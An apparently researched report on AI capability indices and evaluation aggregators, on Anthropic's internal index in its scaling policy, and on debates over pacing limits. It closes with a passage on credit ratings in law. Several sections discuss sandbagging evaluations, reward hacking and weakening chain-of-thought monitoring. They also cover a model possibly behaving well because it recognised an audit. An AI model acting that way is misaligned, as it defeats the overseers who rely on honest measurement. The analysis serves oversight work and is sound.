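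In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its valuation had been $1.7 billion in January. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the round. Both have also backed companies on Arena's leaderboard. Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Lightspeed led a funding round for Anthropic in 2025. Lightspeed's *Arena* lists Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the data and AI company Databricks, as Arena's chairman. When it announced its first investment, LMArena promised to always be neutral.

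### Four kinds of dependence

An aggregator can depend on developers for more than money. It may need early access to their models, rely on them for test results or test questions, or share staff and investors with them.

| | Epoch AI | Artificial Analysis | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from developers | Documented: paid projects, amounts undisclosed | Documented: subscriptions | Documented: paid evaluations |
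| Access to unreleased models | Unclear | Likely, since it sells launch support | Documented: models under codenames |
| Results or questions from developers | Documented: self-reported scores on older benchmarks, and OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath problems | Partner benchmarks in the Cyber Index; it runs the main index's tests itself | None for scores, which come from users' votes |
| Staff or investment ties | Documented: AI stocks, companies not named | Documented: Ng, Friedman and Gross | Documented: investors that also back developers, and Stoica's link to Databricks |

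The strongest evidence of an effect on scores comes from Singh and colleagues, who showed that developers used private access to Arena to test many variants and published only the best result. This arrangement was in place by early 2025, and Arena had no paid service until September, so money is unlikely to explain it. Arena had another reason to cooperate, since unreleased models attract users. Now that developers also pay, Arena has more to lose by restricting private tests.

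Scores can also change when developers supply the results, because they choose the test conditions. The Artificial Analysis founders give this as a reason for running their own tests. Their example in the notes on Podverse is Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which beat GPT-4 on the knowledge test MMLU with the help of a special prompting setup.

There is no public evidence that a payment, an investment or a personal connection changed a score at any of the three organisations. Epoch's record offers some reassurance. It published a score of 11% for o3-mini, although OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and announced a much higher figure. Its index also ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above OpenAI's best model, even though OpenAI has been a much bigger client.

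But such evidence is hard for outsiders to find. Under its contract, Epoch kept OpenAI's name secret until the day of the o3 announcement, and OpenAI's access to the problems became public only after a contractor complained the following month. None of the three organisations publishes its contracts with developers.

Money could also influence an index through the choice of benchmarks. Good benchmarks are expensive, and a developer is more likely to pay for one in a field it cares about. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the ECI and in mathematics but lower in software engineering, so OpenAI benefits when an index contains a lot of mathematics. Nothing suggests that OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath for this reason, and its models did as badly as everyone else's when the benchmark came out. Still, disclosing who paid for each component would let readers check whether one company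 had funded much of the index, and Epoch could recalculate the scores without the benchmarks that company paid for.

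## Anthropic's own version of the index in its safety framework

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) is Anthropic's in-house variant of Epoch's index, and the company uses it in safety decisions. Anthropic introduced it in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's abilities and risks that it published with the model. Anthropic can apply the AECI to models that outsiders can't use yet.

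### Epoch's method with Anthropic's tests

Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and combined Epoch's public scores with its own results in a single fit. In April, the data covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal.

Few models and tests link the public and internal data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with Epoch's. Suppose the few shared results make the internal tests look 3 points harder than they are. Models that Anthropic measured mainly on those tests would then score about 3 points too high relative to other companies' models, but the gaps between Anthropic's own models would barely change. The AECI is therefore better for tracking Anthropic's progress than for comparing its models with competitors'.

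To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic repeats the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. This captures some of the effect of benchmark choice, which Epoch's intervals leave out. But the ranges are probably too narrow. If the index were a simple average, its value would vary only about half as much across random 80% subsets of a list of tests as across new lists of the same length. Every subset also comes from tests that Anthropic chose, and the company says benchmark selection is its greatest uncertainty.

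### The question behind the index

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. One threshold concerns a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Under the version in force in April, a model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automating AI research dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace.

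Anthropic used to test whether a model was close to automating research by giving it research tasks, such as speeding up the training of a small language model. A model that failed them clearly was not close. Mythos Preview passed nearly all of them, so the tasks could no longer rule out that possibility.

The AECI offers a less direct test. Anthropic takes each model's best-scoring setting, keeps only the models that set a new record, and fits two straight lines to their scores over time:

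slope ratio = points per year after the break / points per year before the break

A ratio of 2 means that capability is rising twice as fast as before. The size of a point doesn't affect the ratio, because changing it would change both slopes by the same factor. The ratio still depends on the S-shaped curve in Epoch's formula.

Anthropic reasons that if overall progress hasn't accelerated, AI can't be accelerating it, but this is true only if nothing else is slowing progress down. Anthropic gave some evidence of such a slowdown in the later card for Mythos 5.1, where it wrote that internal use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining its rate of progress. A ratio near 1 would show that progress hasn't doubled, but AI could still be doing a lot of the work. A high ratio is also ambiguous, since more staff, more compute or a good human idea could produce it.

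### Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models Anthropic used as the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analysis of the card, gives the slopes for two of them. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

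The second figure depends on the two months between Opus 4.6, released on February 5, and Mythos Preview, announced on April 7. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 and the ratio about 2.9. A measure that changes this much with an announcement date is a poor basis for a decision.

The distance from the old trend is more informative, and Anthropic published it nine days later in the system card for Opus 4.7. A line through the eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year, close to the 14 points that Epoch AI found for reasoning models on its public index. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above this line, or about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is less than a month of progress and within the margin of error.

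The line rises by about 2.3 points in the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher than Opus 4.6, a gain that would take about seven months at the line's rate.

Opus 4.7's ordinary score is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research. The two models were announced nine days apart, so Mythos Preview had little time to contribute to Opus 4.7, even if staff had been using it internally for a while.

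### Why Anthropic did not count the jump

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though it was less confident about this than for any earlier model. It reached this conclusion mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it didn't seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. One of 18 people surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer.

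Anthropic also had to explain the jump in the AECI. It interviewed the people involved, who attributed the identifiable gains to human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic called this account its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support publicly, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it shared more of them with outside reviewers. The claim is plausible, but the interviewees were judging their own work, and most readers have to take the claim on trust.

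Another argument was that the jump reflects how Anthropic built Mythos Preview, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would appear only in its successors. This is correct, and it seriously limits the AECI's use as an alarm, because a model could accelerate research for months before the effect showed up in the index.

Staff also reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that this less than doubled the overall pace of progress, since researchers also need compute to test their ideas. It said that doubling the pace would take productivity gains about ten times larger. If the pace of progress follows a simple power law in productivity, this estimate implies that a fourfold gain makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

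The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites, estimated that the same fourfold productivity gain would multiply the pace of progress by 1.75. By the same power law, a gain of less than sixfold, rather than fortyfold, would then double the pace. The AECI can't settle this disagreement. The fourfold figure is also doubtful, and METR later told Anthropic that it suspected staff had overestimated the gain.

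Outside analysts generally accepted that Mythos Preview was a big improvement but disagreed about the cause. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that the cause was a larger training run or heavier optimisation for Anthropic's internal benchmarks, and describes the model as a likely outlier. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found a major advance in the model's ability to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). This finding covers only one field, but it makes it unlikely that Anthropic's choice of tests alone explains the jump.

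### A jump or a faster trend

If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump, later models should stay about the same distance above the old line. If progress had become faster, the distance should grow. Anthropic used this reasoning in its next cards, which give these scores:

| System card | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 158.9 | 161.3 | | |
| Opus 5 | | 161.3 | 162.1 | |
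| Mythos 5.1 | | 159.5 | 160.7 | 162.0 |

Mythos 5 came about two months after Mythos Preview and scored 2.4 points higher. The old trend would have meant a gain of 2.3 points over that time, and a trend twice as fast would have meant about 4.7. Anthropic took the result as evidence against compounding acceleration. The score fits the old trend better, but its 95% interval, from 157.3 to 165.4, is too wide to rule out the faster trend.

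Anthropic also has a lot of discretion over which models count as record-setting on its own test. It gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1, "nominally the highest we have measured", but left it out of the slope ratio because the score was statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. By that standard, Mythos 5 should probably not have counted as an advance on Mythos Preview either, but Anthropic included it. The card for Mythos 5.1 then calls Opus 5 "our previous frontier". The decision to leave out Opus 5 doesn't look self-serving, because including it would probably have lowered the ratio slightly.

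Mythos 5.1 was about as far above the old line as its predecessors. Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump looked like a one-time event and had not permanently sped up progress.

A new score undermined that conclusion in November, when Anthropic put Fable 5.2 at 179.4, more than 17 points above Mythos 5.1. That gap equals about 15 months of progress at the old rate. Earlier refits had moved scores by less than 2 points, so a change in the calculation probably doesn't explain most of it. Two jumps in seven months, the second larger than the first, are hard to distinguish from a faster trend.

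### 174 or 179.4

Fable and Mythos models with the same version number are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Their scores can therefore be compared.

| Version | Epoch's index | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 161 | 161.3 |
| 5.1 | 164 | 162.0 |
| 5.2 | 174 | 179.4 |

Anthropic's and Epoch's scores for Fable 5 were almost identical. The news site ProPakistani reported Epoch's score as 161, which made Fable 5 the first Anthropic model to lead the public index since 2024. For version 5.2, the two scores differ by 5.4 points, equivalent to nearly five months of progress on Epoch's trend.

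Both indices set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, so version 5.2 is 44 points above it on Epoch's scale and 49.4 points above it on Anthropic's, a gap 12% larger. If the only difference were that Anthropic's points are 12% smaller, version 5 would have scored about 165 on the AECI. A difference in units is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Anthropic's internal tests may include harder tasks on which Fable 5.2 can still show an improvement. Anthropic also uses each model's best setting, whereas Epoch runs its own tests at default settings. Or Anthropic may have optimised the model for tests its staff look at every day. These explanations imply very different levels of capability, and outsiders can't choose between them without seeing the tests.

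### What outsiders could check

Anthropic has better data for this job than Epoch does. It can measure a model before release and draw on hundreds of tests that other developers can't train on. A score that arrives after release is of little use to a company deciding whether its next model needs stronger safeguards.

Outsiders at first had only a chart of the scores. A statistical consultant read the scores off it to write *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, which points out that Anthropic had mistakenly set the second release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, where Epoch uses the first. Anthropic corrected this in the Opus 4.7 card. If it also used Epoch's second anchor, GPT-5 at 150, the mistake would have stretched the scale, which may be why the old trend fell from about 15.6 points a year in the first card to 13.6 in the second. The mistake would not have affected the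 slope ratio.

Anthropic gave METR Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks, and METR staff later spent eleven weeks at the company. They estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

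The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The limited link between the public and internal data makes it hard to tell which explanation is right.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for that share of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, its contribution is a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is short of the "AI-attributable 2×" that Anthropic looks for in its system cards.

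Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the July 2026 version of the policy differently. On this reading, total progress has to be twice as fast as before, or Anthropic has to expect it to be, and AI has to be a plausible cause. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but days later it still judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met it. Mowshowitz objected to that decision. Cotra's reading seems closer to the purpose of an early warning, but an estimate with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.9 can't show whether the true figure is above 2.

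Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but the public version of Anthropic's own August report also sounded more certain than the private one. Publicly, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher.

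## OpenAI and Anthropic on how to measure a limit on capability

Anthropic uses its index to judge whether progress has sped up. An agreed limit on capability needs a more robust measure, because a company that reaches the limit has to stop. In November and December 2026, senior scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in public about what that measure should be.

### Proposals to pace AI development

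In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". About a week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published several ideas for doing this in the United States.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the government set minimum shares of computing power that companies must devote to certain uses, perhaps 70% to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research whose code and results the company has to publish. That would leave 5% for private research on better models. The government would measure frontier models with something like the ECI, ideally with some private benchmarks included, and adjust the minimum shares based on the results.

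The government would use the index roughly as a central bank uses inflation figures. If the index rose too fast, the government could tighten the shares, then correct any mistake at the next reading. No company would have to stop because one model scored a point too high. This is closer to tracking than to a legal trigger, but companies would still benefit if their models looked weak, because a slow rise in the index would mean looser rules.

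Lifland and colleagues also propose a cap on the models that companies may use to automate their own research, but they set this cap by date instead of by score. A company could use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Epoch estimates that the frontier has recently advanced by 16.6 ECI points a year, so nine months corresponds to about 12 points. Outsiders can check a date more easily than a score, but a date-based cap applies regardless of how capable the older model already is.

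### Pachocki's case for pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had been calling for slowdowns since September. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. OpenAI's main monitoring method is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Pachocki warned that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because better pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) makes models smarter even when they write out no reasoning. If that is right, it is a specific reason to watch pretraining.

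On November 22, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed pretraining loss as a measure that developers could compare with each other and use in shared safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token (a word or part of a word) in a large text gives the loss:

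loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next token)

perplexity = exp(loss)

A token the model gave a 90% probability adds 0.11 to the sum, and one it gave a 10% probability adds 2.30. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. GPT-4o's loss was 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss was 0.761 (47%), and an unreleased model's was 0.732 (48%).

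According to 机器之心's summary of the argument for this measure, loss captures broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as easily as benchmarks, and may give early warning of abilities that nobody has tested for. Developers can also measure it before the reinforcement learning stage, which may carry its own risks. It needs no answer key or grader, so it avoids many of the problems that Epoch and Artificial Analysis have to manage.

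*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki himself named. Losses are hard to compare across companies, don't correspond to particular dangerous abilities, and don't reflect progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows how low the loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable.

Comparison across companies is probably the easiest of these problems to fix. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 20 on a passage. If one company's software splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other's into 20, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead removes the difference. The companies would also need to test on the same text, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble a shared dataset fairly easily.

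### A sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's figures covered 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. For METR, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected lines to the released models' losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. 机器之心 gives METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 4 to 10 times. The ECI didn't accelerate nearly as much, so a given fall in loss doesn't reliably correspond to a given rise in the ECI.

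That makes it hard to choose a limit. If the companies agreed to stop once the loss was 0.02 below the current best, they would reach the limit in about eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new rate.

The new rate may not last. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing for two years to scale up pretraining. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw treats this as the default explanation and doesn't claim to have proved it, but OpenAI's own chart supports it. The chart shows that GPT-5.2 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older, as *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out.

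Anthropic's figures also fit gw's explanation. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 to 0.279, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, or about 0.025 a year. Anthropic tests on different data, so its losses can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, but the change in pace can, and Anthropic's pace increased by far less than sevenfold.

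Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of how it was measured. The set of held-out code is small, and recent models train on more code, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase adds that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens and may not have corrected for the change.

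### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan replied on December 4. He called loss an excellent research tool, published Anthropic's own figures, and argued that loss would make a poor limit. His best evidence sets OpenAI's losses beside its models' AECI scores. 机器之心 gives the numbers:

| | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
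| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have practically the same loss, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279, but score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 respectively.

In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be capable of, but not the most. A low loss is therefore a good reason to suspect that a model is capable, but a high loss is no evidence that it is safe to proceed. This makes loss poorly suited to enforcing a limit, which requires an estimate of the most a model can do.

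All these examples date from 2024 and early 2025, when developers were first applying reinforcement learning to reasoning on a large scale. Kaplan's figures for 2026 are kinder to Pachocki:

| Claude model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
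| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Ranking these seven models by loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by AECI. The only exception is the August internal model, which has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower AECI score. Loss seems to track capability quite well within one company while its methods stay similar. But a limit on loss would give the company a reason to change its methods, and loss might then stop tracking capability.

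The table also shows a problem with the AECI, which is that a model's score can change after publication. Anthropic scored version 5 at about 161 and version 5.1 at 162 in its earlier system cards, but Kaplan's chart puts them at 169.9 and 174.6, most likely because Anthropic has recalculated the index. Version 5.2 is only 4.8 points ahead of version 5.1 on the new scale, so most of the 17-point difference between version 5.1's old score and version 5.2's score seems to come from the recalculation. This also weakens the case for a second sudden leap in Anthropic's progress. If the companies had agreed on a limit of 170 AECI points, version 5.1 would have been 8 points under it by the old calculation and almost 5 points over it by the new one.

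### How much a limit on loss would slow progress

A limit on loss could still be useful if progress after pretraining is slow. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tries to measure the speed of this progress using open-weight models. Developers publish these models after training them, so anyone can calculate their loss.

He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 for which he could find both an ECI score and the underlying base model. He measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' training data ended, corrected for tokens, and fitted a straight-line relation:

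ECI = constant + (effect of loss × loss) + (6.9 × years since the start)

Among models with equally good pretraining, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the period. The 6.9-point difference is 52% of that yearly improvement, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

If this also held for the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, so that over two years the best models would gain about 14 points instead of 27. Ivanov notes that a slowdown of that size might be enough, depending on the limit's purpose.

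The estimate is fairly robust within its own data. Ivanov got similar results measuring the loss on code, web pages or a mixture, which suggests that Ord's worry about code matters less than it might seem. Restricting the analysis to one developer changed the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the margins of error.

Ivanov says it is much less certain that the figure applies to OpenAI or Anthropic. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would move staff and computing power to the later stages, so progress at a fixed loss would probably be faster than in his data. On the other hand, developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger proprietary models. Some of their gains at a fixed loss may come from this, and would shrink if a limit held the stronger models back. The sample also starts after the arrival of reasoning models. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude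 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gained 10.5 points in eight months with no change in loss, or about 16 points a year. Another invention that produced gains this large could cancel most of the slowdown.

Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour a limit on loss because companies could add other restrictions to it later. They call the limit good, but "less good than other pacing proposals".

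### The advantage of looking weak

In every case of gaming on Chatbot Arena, developers were trying to raise their scores. Under a limit on capability, they would want low scores. A company that once tested 20 variants and published the best result could instead report the worst, and chance variation between the variants would lower its score as much as it had raised it before.

According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks this makes loss an especially bad choice, because a company can worsen its loss while giving up almost nothing. It could change how quickly the model's learning slows at the end of training, add a second training objective, or use a method that doesn't predict the next token. None of these changes has to weaken the model that reinforcement learning produces. Customers never see the loss, so they wouldn't complain.

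Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, which Ivanov also uses. A model that never writes the letter Z assigns a probability of zero to every token that contains one. Since −ln(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test makes the model's average loss infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice that trick immediately. But companies also change their training objectives for good scientific reasons, and even an honest auditor may be unsure whether a particular change counts as gaming.

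Kaplan argues that it is harder for a company to lower its score on a composite index. The index measures the finished model on tasks that resemble what customers pay for, so the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an audit is more likely to expose a lie.

This argument is mostly convincing for released models. Epoch and Artificial Analysis can test the product themselves, and a company that deliberately made it worse would lose business. But some developers tune their models for benchmarks in ways that do little for customers, and they could lower their scores by stopping, without making their products worse.

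### Models without customers

The models that matter most for a limit are often unreleased. Anthropic's November model, the most capable the company uses internally, scores 186.3, which is 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. OpenAI also has an unreleased model with a lower loss than any model it sells. Outsiders can't test these models, which have no customers to object to a poor result.

Part of Kaplan's argument holds, because staff at both companies rely on their best models, and making one worse would slow the company's own research. But a company could report a low score without weakening the model its researchers use, by testing it at a low reasoning setting, with a clumsy scaffold, or before the final weeks of training. Some of this would be lying, though much of it would be a choice of test conditions, and there is no agreed standard for judging those choices. Kaplan's own comparison puts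 GPT-6.2 Astra at 176.4, 3 points below Fable 5.2, but Anthropic tested the Claude models in their best internal configurations and OpenAI's in their public ones.

A company could also stay under the limit by building specialized models. Suppose an index gives equal weight to coding, science, business tasks and factual knowledge, and the limit is 68. A general model that scores 70 on all four is over the limit. A model built only for AI research might score 95 on coding and 55 on the rest, which averages 65 and puts it under the limit. Customers might not want such a model, but an AI company could use thousands of copies to automate AI research, which the open letter asked governments to pace.

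Private benchmarks would help because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail them and stay under the limit. On leaderboards, private benchmarks stop developers from learning the answers to raise their scores. Lifland and colleagues would also give third parties access to internal models, so that the developer doesn't run the tests itself.

Kaplan also wants outside checks, by embedded evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this, according to 机器之心. The evaluators could check which model the staff use and run it at its strongest setting. Without them, the claim that a company can't easily lower its composite score holds only for the models it sells.

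The same evaluators could also protect a limit on loss. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. With competent evaluators inside the company, the composite has a smaller advantage over loss than Kaplan suggests. It still has some advantage because an evaluator can show that a model performs a task better than the company reported. A dispute about loss may instead depend on whether an unusual training method had a legitimate purpose.

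### Whether a limit would make training riskier

Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would probably lead companies to take smaller pretrained models and apply far more reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. If an environment rewards the wrong behaviour, a model trained heavily enough on it may learn to raise its score even when that means doing the task badly.

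Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through the same round of training after pretraining. An automated audit scored them for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining behaved better. He calls this result preliminary. There are only four models, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, so it may have behaved well because it recognised the audit.

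Pachocki's concern about hidden reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, and Kaplan accepts the facts behind it. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to read, while Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. Kaplan answers that better pretraining also improves the models that do the monitoring. He may be right that monitoring will keep up, but he offers less evidence for that prediction than OpenAI has for the decline in how much written reasoning reveals. Neither company has shown which kind of training is more dangerous, so there is good reason not to limit only one kind.

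### Kaplan's combination

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a composite index such as the ECI for the finished model, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research, including how involved people still are. The proposal doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, because Anthropic's models lead OpenAI's on Anthropic's own index and would probably reach a common limit on the composite first.

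Each addition measures something that loss does not. The composite would have flagged o3, and tests of evasion address a danger that neither loss nor a general index measures. The estimate of research speed comes closest to measuring what the companies fear, though METR's work at Anthropic shows that its margins of error are wide.

The companies would still need a rule for when the measures disagree. If a company had to stop when a model crossed any one limit, GPT-4.5's low loss would have halted it even though the other measures gave weaker evidence of danger. If a company had to stop only when a model crossed every limit, it could avoid stopping by keeping the model within one of them, and loss would be the easiest measure to manipulate. A sensible compromise would be to use loss only as a lower bound, so that a low loss would trigger closer testing but the decision to stop would depend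 on tests of the finished model.

Any limit that works also creates what Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Researchers keep finding better methods that their company isn't allowed to use, and if the limit ends or someone steals the methods, capability can rise very quickly. A cap on general capability would create a somewhat larger overhang than a cap on loss, because a cap on loss lets companies use their improvements in later training. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also limit research on better pretraining methods. They point out that Pachocki doesn't say who would decide whether a company had exceeded the limit.

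Kaplan pairs his measures with a waiting period proposed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. After training a new frontier model, a company would not use it for AI research for a set number of days, which would give evaluators time to test it. Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Like the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule, the waiting period is measured in calendar time, so a company couldn't shorten it by making its model look weak. Someone would still have to decide which models count as frontier.

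## Credit ratings: what happened when law relied on private scores

Financial regulators have been writing private credit ratings into law since the 1930s. A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Standard & Poor's (S&P) uses grades from AAA down to D, for default. Most grades have three notches, such as A+, A and A−. Debt rated BBB− or better is "investment grade", and anything lower is "speculative grade", or junk.

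### How an opinion acquired legal force

John Moody began rating American railroad bonds in 1909 and sold the ratings to investors. In the 1930s, bank regulators told banks not to buy bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative.

The biggest step came in 1975, when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, changed its rule on how much capital brokers must hold to absorb losses. A broker could hold less capital against a bond if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had rated it investment grade. The SEC recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch, but it didn't define the term or set standards for their methods.

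Other regulators then used the same list. Money market funds could buy only short-term debt with one of the top two ratings. State insurance regulators also tied capital requirements to ratings. In the 2000s, a life insurer had to hold capital equal to roughly 1.3% of a bond's value if the bond was rated BBB and 4.6% if it was rated BB, so a downgrade of one notch could more than triple the requirement.

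Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital from 2004, went furthest. Under its standard method, each rating had a risk weight, and a bank calculated its minimum capital as follows:

capital = amount held × risk weight × 8%

The table applies this to $100 million of debt. A securitisation tranche is a slice of a security backed by a pool of loans.

| Rating | Weight, company loan | Capital | Weight, securitisation tranche | Capital |
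|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6 million | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $4 million | 50% | $4 million |
| BBB+ to BBB− | 100% | $8 million | 100% | $8 million |
| BB+ to BB− | 100% | $8 million | 350% | $28 million |
| B+ and below | 150% | $12 million | Full deduction | $100 million |

Suppose a bank owns $100 million of an AAA tranche. It needs $1.6 million of capital to hold it (100 × 0.20 × 0.08). If the agency cuts the rating to BB, the bank needs $28 million for the same asset. It has to raise the extra capital or sell the tranche, probably while other banks are trying to sell theirs.

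The steps also had odd effects. A fall from AAA to AA− did not change the requirement, but a fall of one more notch multiplied it by 2.5. An unrated company had a weight of 100%, so the weakest companies were better off with no rating than with a bad one.

Most American banks had not adopted Basel II when the financial crisis began, but a US rule from 2001 already gave AAA and AA tranches the same 20% risk weight.

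### From investor-pays to issuer-pays

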